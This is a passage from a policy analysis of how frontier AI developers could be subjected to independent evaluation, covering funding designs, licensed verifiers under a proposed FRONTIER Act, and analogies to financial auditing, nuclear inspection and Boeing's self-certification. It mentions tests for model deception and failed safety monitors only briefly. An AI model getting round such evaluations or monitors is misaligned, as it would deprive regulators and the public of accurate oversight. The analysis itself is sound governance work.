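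The reform therefore raised p through inspections, raised L through fines and bans, and lowered R by limiting consulting, but the audited company still chose and paid its auditor. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues report that inspectors have since raised repeated concerns about careless, box-ticking audits. The inspections exposed poor work that investors would not otherwise have known about, but fear of inspection evidently did not prevent it.

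### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which pays for research on how air pollution affects health, has relied on shared funding since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the makers of cars and engines each supply about half of its core budget. One committee of scientists selects the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit its funders.

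Its best-known test came after the EPA set limits on very fine particles in the air in 1997. The agency had relied partly on two large studies that linked such particles to early deaths, and industry groups questioned those studies. The institute commissioned a new team to reanalyse the original data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings, which was unwelcome to car makers, but they continued to fund the institute.

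Joint funding limits what either side can threaten. If either the car makers or the government withdrew, the institute could still operate on the other's half. A fund for AI evaluation could use the same split, though Congress or a parliament could cut the public share for its own reasons.

However, the institute had an easier task than an AI evaluator. A finding about particles affects all car makers to some degree, so none has much reason to leave on its own. An AI evaluation usually names one developer, and a harsh evaluation may help that developer's rivals. The institute is probably a better example to follow for funding shared research, such as improved tests for deception, than for judging whether a particular company's model is safe.

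### Pooled funds, levies and assignment for AI

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would collect money from frontier developers and choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would be between $10 million and $50 million for a leading company, similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. A share of total spending on computing would be fairer, because a developer that rents its computing power has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres.

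A pooled fund would also stop an evaluator's income from depending on any one developer, a problem evaluators can't solve alone. Financial auditors often treat getting 10% or 15% of their income from one client as a threat to independence. An AI evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from six developers would get about 17% from each, so it would exceed both thresholds even if it worked for most frontier developers. A pooled fund would remove that dependence, but the evaluator would still depend heavily on the fund itself.

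A company could still put pressure on the people who run the fund. If five developers each paid $30 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. The evaluator that wrote the report might lose very little, but the fund's staff might prefer a gentler evaluator for the next company that seemed likely to leave. A long notice period would reduce this pressure, because a company that had to keep paying for, say, three years after it left would gain little by leaving over a harsh report.

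Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Their precedent is the AI Safety Fund when the Meridian Institute ran it. The companies' association has since taken over that fund, so a new one would need a rule barring contributors from ever managing it, even if the original manager closes.

A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving and prevent a developer from saving money by never joining. The 2026 paper *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes such a system, in which companies pay for evaluation but neither choose the evaluator nor influence the outcome. A separate administrator collects and spends the money, a public body approves its budget and fees, and an independent auditor checks its accounts every year.

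The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators. One body would be simpler to set up than two, but if it has paid an evaluator for years, it may be reluctant to withdraw accreditation because this would cast doubt on its own choices. Separate organisations for funding and accreditation would avoid this conflict.

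A regulator could also assign evaluators directly, regardless of who pays them. This removes the developer's choice but lets an official choose someone agreeable instead. The danger is real in the United States, where *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to the effective altruism movement. An administration could exclude or favour these evaluators depending on whether it agreed with the critics. Drawing the evaluator at random from a published list would limit both the official's and the developer's influence over the choice. People would then argue over who gets on the list, but outsiders could at least see that argument.

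### Payment by insurers

An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a direct interest in an accurate evaluation. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that having insurers pay evaluators deserves particular attention. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer much lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluations.

But the insurer's losses are capped at the limit of its policy. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $500 million or $50 billion. It therefore has good reason to pay for tests of common, moderately expensive failures and much less reason to investigate rare catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for ordinary risks in the use of AI systems. Some insurers have started to exclude harm from AI altogether.

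A second difficulty is that insurers compete for developers' business. A developer that can choose its insurer may prefer one whose evaluators are easy to satisfy, so R would reappear as the business an insurer might lose. Insurers could resist this pressure better if they all had to use evaluators from a shared pool.

### Brundage's audit system

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier developers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute's aim as making such audits "effective and universal". AVERI does not carry out audits itself, so it has no audit clients to please.

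AVERI does have donors with an interest in the subject. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Its supporters included Coefficient Giving, current and former employees of frontier developers, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that writes standards which audits could check. Two of Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* also worked for that insurer, and several others worked for evaluators that could gain from more demand for audits. These ties are a reason to examine the paper's cost estimates and recommendations carefully, though people who had never done such work would know less about what it costs.

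Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

1. **Limited:** Auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and mostly trust the company's statements. They might find a dangerous ability that appears in standard tests. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
2. **Moderate:** Auditors spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests. They could discover that it had reported only its best results. The cost starts at about $1 million.
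3. **High:** Auditors work with the company for several years and can examine anything, including the internal workings of its models. They could find most attempts to conceal a problem.
4. **Very high:** Auditors check continuously for deliberate deception, with enough certainty to verify an international treaty. Like high assurance, this could cost several million dollars a year.

They recommend limited assurance for frontier AI in general and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered high assurance very difficult at the time of writing and very high assurance impossible.

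These estimates suggest that money is not the main obstacle. A $50 million contribution to the AI Assessment Fund could pay for dozens of moderate audits a year. Six high-assurance audits would cost $30 million, even at $5 million each. A levy much smaller than 0.05% might therefore be enough, or the fund could spend the rest on training evaluators.

The system's weakness is that developers could continue to pay their own auditors at the two levels Brundage and colleagues recommend for now. The money must come from elsewhere only at high assurance and above. Brundage and colleagues preferred to end direct financial dependence and wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but found too little evidence to recommend one. Their caution is understandable because few experiments exist, but once developers and auditors have built profitable relationships, both will have reasons to oppose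 a change.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If each company hires its own auditors, there will be more evaluation, but R will stay as high as before.

Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron. It could ask a second auditor with equal access to repeat an audit, which would raise p. It could also withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, which would raise L. As in the reform after Enron, neither power would stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to make this harder, but a developer can still compare how auditors have treated its rivals.

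### Boards, exits and the supply of evaluators

The designs differ in who would control them, whether a company could escape and how many evaluators could take turns:

| Design | Who appoints the board | Can a company leave? | Who could rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund | Undecided | Yes | A small group of AI evaluators |
| Compulsory levy | Depends on the law | Only by leaving the market | The same group, plus any that the levy trains |
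| Assignment by a regulator | The government controls the regulator | Only by leaving the market | The regulator's approved list |
| Payment by insurers | Each insurer's shareholders | Yes, unless the law requires insurance | Evaluators that insurers trust |
| Oversight body proposed by Brundage and colleagues | Possibly several governments | Yes, unless the law requires audits | Accredited auditors |
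| Health Effects Institute | Initially, the EPA and industry by agreement | Yes | Many university scientists |
| US audit oversight since 2002 | The SEC | Only by leaving US public markets | Mainly four large firms for the biggest companies |

A board appointed by companies may protect them, and one appointed by a single government may change direction after an election. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove members, and giving substantial representation to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. This would make the board harder to capture, but the board could deadlock when governments disagree about what counts as dangerous.

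Rotation may be the hardest problem in the short term. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the first year, and auditors offered to do more work than the new system needed. But in AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier models, including those in government. Demand is rising quickly. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory audits.

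The number of organisations also overstates the choice of evaluators, because each organisation specialises. Suppose six developers need an evaluation of biological risks and three organisations can do it well. Each organisation takes two developers, and if the developers change evaluators every three years, all three organisations will have evaluated every developer within nine years. If only one organisation is qualified, the fund has nobody else to assign. Even with three, given the ties that Bak-Coleman mapped, a developer could change evaluators and still face people with the same funders and outlook.

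Brundage told Kahn that teams could combine people from audit firms, security testing companies, AI safety non-profits and universities. This would bring in outsiders sooner than waiting for new evaluators to grow. Evaluators should still rotate less often than auditors did in Gujarat, where each visit took only about a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn how a client works, as they would at a frontier developer.

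A fund could begin with fields where several organisations are already qualified, choosing one at random and asking another to repeat part of its work. In other fields, it could publish its reasons for each choice while paying to train other evaluators. The fund could not itself give an evaluator access to a model, so contributing developers would have to promise in advance to admit whoever it selected. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that disliked the selection could still refuse and leave.

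## Giving outside scrutiny a basis in law

Unlike a contract, a law can bind developers that have not agreed to outside scrutiny. It can give inspectors a right of entry, so that a developer cannot turn them away because their last report was harsh. It can also forbid companies to sue, dismiss or shut out people who report problems, and penalise companies that refuse to cooperate.

A law can also require evaluators to tell an official about a serious danger. If Transluce finds one in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation has to be told. Few developers would agree to this in a contract, since it would let an outsider report their worst failures to the government.

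### What binds developers now

| | Main demands | Who can enforce it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; open models to official evaluation | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Nobody directly, though the Commission enforces the Act behind it | None of its own |
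| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety policy and follow it; report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | Nobody | None |

Only the EU has a legal right of access to developers' models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model if the documents are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations and can ask for access to source code. The Commission can order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine them for refusing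 access. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $50 billion a year would be $1.5 billion.

The EU has the least power over models that companies have not put on the market, and outside scrutiny may matter most for those models. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so lawyers can dispute how far it applies to a model that a company uses only internally.

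Developers that sign the code of practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. A public call for applicants that stays open for 20 working days counts as such a search. The developer still chooses the evaluator. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

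SB 53 requires large developers to report how much they used outside evaluators, but a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. Under the same law, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law gives inspectors access to developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.002% of $50 billion, so the threat of bad publicity probably does more than the fine to make a large developer comply.

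The White House Accord comes closer to requiring outside scrutiny, but nobody can enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

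The companies have since accepted dates for these steps. By the end of January they should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held the board committee's first meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A listed company that lied to investors about keeping its pledges could face a securities case, but one that openly abandoned them would probably face no legal penalty.

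### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The main U.S. proposal to make outside scrutiny compulsory is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create licensed private inspectors, called independent verification organisations. A developer would have to hire one if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in such spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety policies.

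A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Applicants would have to submit their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would write them as regulations within 180 days.

The developer would choose and hire its verifier, but the bill does not specify how it should pay. For the yearly audit, the developer may pay the auditor, but not on condition of a favourable result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The regulations could extend these terms to verifiers, or adopt the levy that some supporters of licensed verification have proposed. As the bill stands, a verifier would have much the same reason to please the developer as an evaluator has today.

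A verifier would have access to the developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and a developer that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the text before an official saw it. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would address any faults, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The developer would have to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

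A bad verdict would not by itself stop a release, and the bill does not directly require developers to make the recommended corrections, though the regulations might. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

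This would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If they had justified the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 on that ground, they would have owed the company written reasons and a hearing.

**How a licence is lost.** The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that misled the government, lost its independence, fell behind the technology or failed in its duties. A verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. That exception rewards verifiers for recording problems, but could encourage them to list every conceivable fault, making the important ones hard to find.

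Suppose a verifier has three clients that each pay $5 million a year, and it expects the work to last five years. If a harsh report raises its chance of losing one client by 50 percentage points, its expected loss from reporting honestly is $5 million × 0.5 × 5 = $12.5 million. If it softened the report and was exposed, it would lose its licence and all three clients, or $75 million. Honesty is then the more profitable choice if the chance of exposure is above one in six. If Commerce assigned the verifiers, and a harsh report raised the chance of losing a client by only 5 percentage points, the expected loss would fall to $1.25 million, and honesty would be more profitable at any chance of exposure above 1.7%.

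Lawsuits would add little to these penalties, because verifiers would be immune from claims over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their own wilful misconduct. Without immunity, few organisations might accept the work, since claims from one catastrophe could far exceed their assets. But immunity also makes the threat of losing their licence the main penalty for careless work.

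### The case for licensing and the bill's prospects

Supporters prefer licensing to detailed rules because AI changes faster than legislation. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the bill draws on specialists' expertise without writing technical standards into law. Fathom, a non-profit that helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, wants a competitive market in which verifiers are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

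Accountability for outcomes works well when failures are common enough to count. If a restaurant inspector misses dirty kitchens, cases of food poisoning will soon reveal it. But an AI verifier could approve inadequate safeguards for ten years before a catastrophe revealed the mistake, and a catastrophe might never occur. Competition could also push verifiers towards leniency, as it did when bond issuers began paying Standard & Poor's for ratings.

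The bill's standard is also hard to apply. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that is good at finding dangerous behaviour may have no special skill at predicting how many lives a model will save through medical research. A developer could use optimistic forecasts to justify a risk that the verifier considers alarming.

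LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill has been in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some states are exploring the same idea. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of licensed verification, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

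The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law SB 315 as targets. Developers would follow one federal set of rules, stricter in most respects, instead of several state sets. But a later administration could write weak regulations or understaff the new office, and states could not fill the gap.

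### Resident nuclear inspectors and Boeing's own certifiers

Two older American systems put the people who check safety inside the companies they check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) usually keeps at least two of its inspectors at each nuclear power plant. It began doing this in the late 1970s and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The plant must give inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC moves inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't become too attached to one plant.

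The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose a different arrangement for aircraft. From 2009, it let a unit within Boeing approve much of the company's work on the agency's behalf. Boeing selected and paid the unit's members, who were its own employees. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. In Boeing's survey that year, 39% of the employees who responded reported possible undue pressure.

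During development, Boeing strengthened software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and key FAA officials did not know how powerful it had become. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose for this work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

Both groups had desks inside the company and detailed knowledge of its work, so closeness alone does not explain the different results. These features probably matter more:

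| | Nuclear inspectors | Boeing's certifiers before 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | Boeing |
| Career depends on | The regulator | Boeing |
| Rotation | Required | Not required |
| What the regulator sees | What its own staff find | Mostly what the company passes on |

The nuclear industry also pays for its inspections, since the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees. But plants pay the agency, which pays the inspectors, so a plant that dislikes an inspector cannot hire another.

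Comparing two systems in different industries can't show how much each feature contributed. Nuclear plants are also easier to inspect, because most US reactors run for decades with designs that change slowly. The FAA, by contrast, delegated work partly because it lacked the staff to assess new technology, a problem that is worse for AI regulators.

Resident inspectors can also fail, and their independence can be of limited use when their superiors are reluctant to act. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The inspectors on site had missed it. The NRC had also let the plant postpone an inspection, and its inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision.

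The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access much like that of nuclear inspectors, but would let the developer choose them. The Act's text does not require verifiers to rotate, but its regulations could limit how long a verifier may serve one developer and send the verifier's fees through the Commerce Department, which would bring the system closer to the nuclear model. Voluntary embedded evaluators resemble nuclear inspectors even less, since the developer can end their access.

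### Testing models without an invitation

Anyone can test a released model, but a researcher who tries to make one misbehave may break the company's terms of use. The company could close the researcher's account or sue. Since 2022, US prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and research into bias or manipulation may not count as security research.

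In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, and a university or other outside body might decide who qualifies. They proposed both as voluntary commitments, but a legislature could make them compulsory.

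The EU code includes a version of this for independent evaluators who have been given access by signatories. A signatory may not retaliate against them for their tests or publications if they meet certain conditions, such as not misusing customers' data and not seriously endangering the public. It also may not delay publication for more than 30 working days, unless disclosure would seriously increase the risk. By contrast, Anthropic's veto over METR's October review had no time limit. The code does little for someone who simply opens an account and starts testing, because researchers must apply for access under it.

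Critics worry that someone seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to register beforehand and to report dangerous findings privately would reduce this risk. A safe harbour could also exclude anyone who uses or sells what they find.

Safe harbours cost little, and they protect researchers whom no developer would choose as evaluators. A company cannot avoid tougher scrutiny by choosing a lenient evaluator if other researchers can publish without its permission. But uninvited researchers can test only what the public can use, so they cannot examine an unreleased model or find out whether a company monitors its own agents.

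### Protection for people inside

Employees can report problems that outsiders wouldn't know to look for. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a problem. Employees can sue if the company retaliates.

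These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who works on something else and notices that a safety monitor has failed may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous behaviour in AI development is legal. SB 53 also leaves out contractors, so it would not protect a METR or Apollo evaluator working at a developer's office.

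EU law is broader. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect former staff, contractors and contractors' employees as well as current staff. But they protect only people who report a suspected breach of the law, so they may not cover someone who reports a danger that the Act does not address.

The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, although its June parent draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists whistleblower protections in its contents. The bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents in confidence, but confidentiality does little to protect an employee whose manager can guess who filed the report. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive the bill's limits on state law, since protecting staff is not one of the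 three areas reserved for the federal government.

Protecting insiders would also make outside evaluators more effective. If the law protected any employee who approached an evaluator, and any evaluator who took the matter to a regulator, OpenAI would have less control over which of its staff Apollo hears from.

### Entrenchment, secrets and captured verifiers

An industry critic objected to the parent draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Opponents of compulsory scrutiny also fear that it would protect large companies from competition.

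The costs of the FRONTIER Act would fall mostly on companies that can easily afford them. A developer that only just met the threshold for needing a licensed verifier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so verification costing $5 million a year would be 0.15% of its spending. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies, but a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model for $500 million would need neither a verifier nor an audit.

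Informal arrangements can favour large companies too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers had complained about a voluntary framework from an August White House meeting with the industry's leaders. A published law at least lets a newcomer read the rules and challenge them in court.

Leaks are a more serious concern. A verifier with several clients would hold secrets worth billions of dollars to each client's rivals, and one of its staff might later join a rival. The bill allows developers to impose narrowly tailored security measures, such as confidentiality requirements, and exempts the reports from freedom of information requests. Having verifiers read sensitive files on the developer's premises would reduce the risk further, as would barring their staff from moving straight to a rival developer.

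Law can also make redactions easier to check. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would still let developers redact trade secrets, so even if it had been in force, the public might have seen no more of METR's evidence about Anthropic than it did. But Anthropic would have had to justify each type of redaction, and the Under Secretary could have read the full text and decided whether Anthropic had removed too much.

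The bill's best protection against captured verifiers is the Under Secretary's power to order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But federal recognition did not solve this problem for credit rating agencies. The SEC had recognised the main agencies for decades when they gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created those securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

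Verifiers could also become too dependent on the government that licenses them. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI staff had been told to report informally to an office of the White House. The bill puts a different official in charge of licensing, but that official would answer to the Commerce Secretary, as CAISI does. A verifier that criticised a company the White House favoured might fear losing its licence. Random assignment would reduce only the developer's influence over a verifier. To reduce the government's influence, the law could let a verifier keep its licence until a court had reviewed a decision to revoke it.
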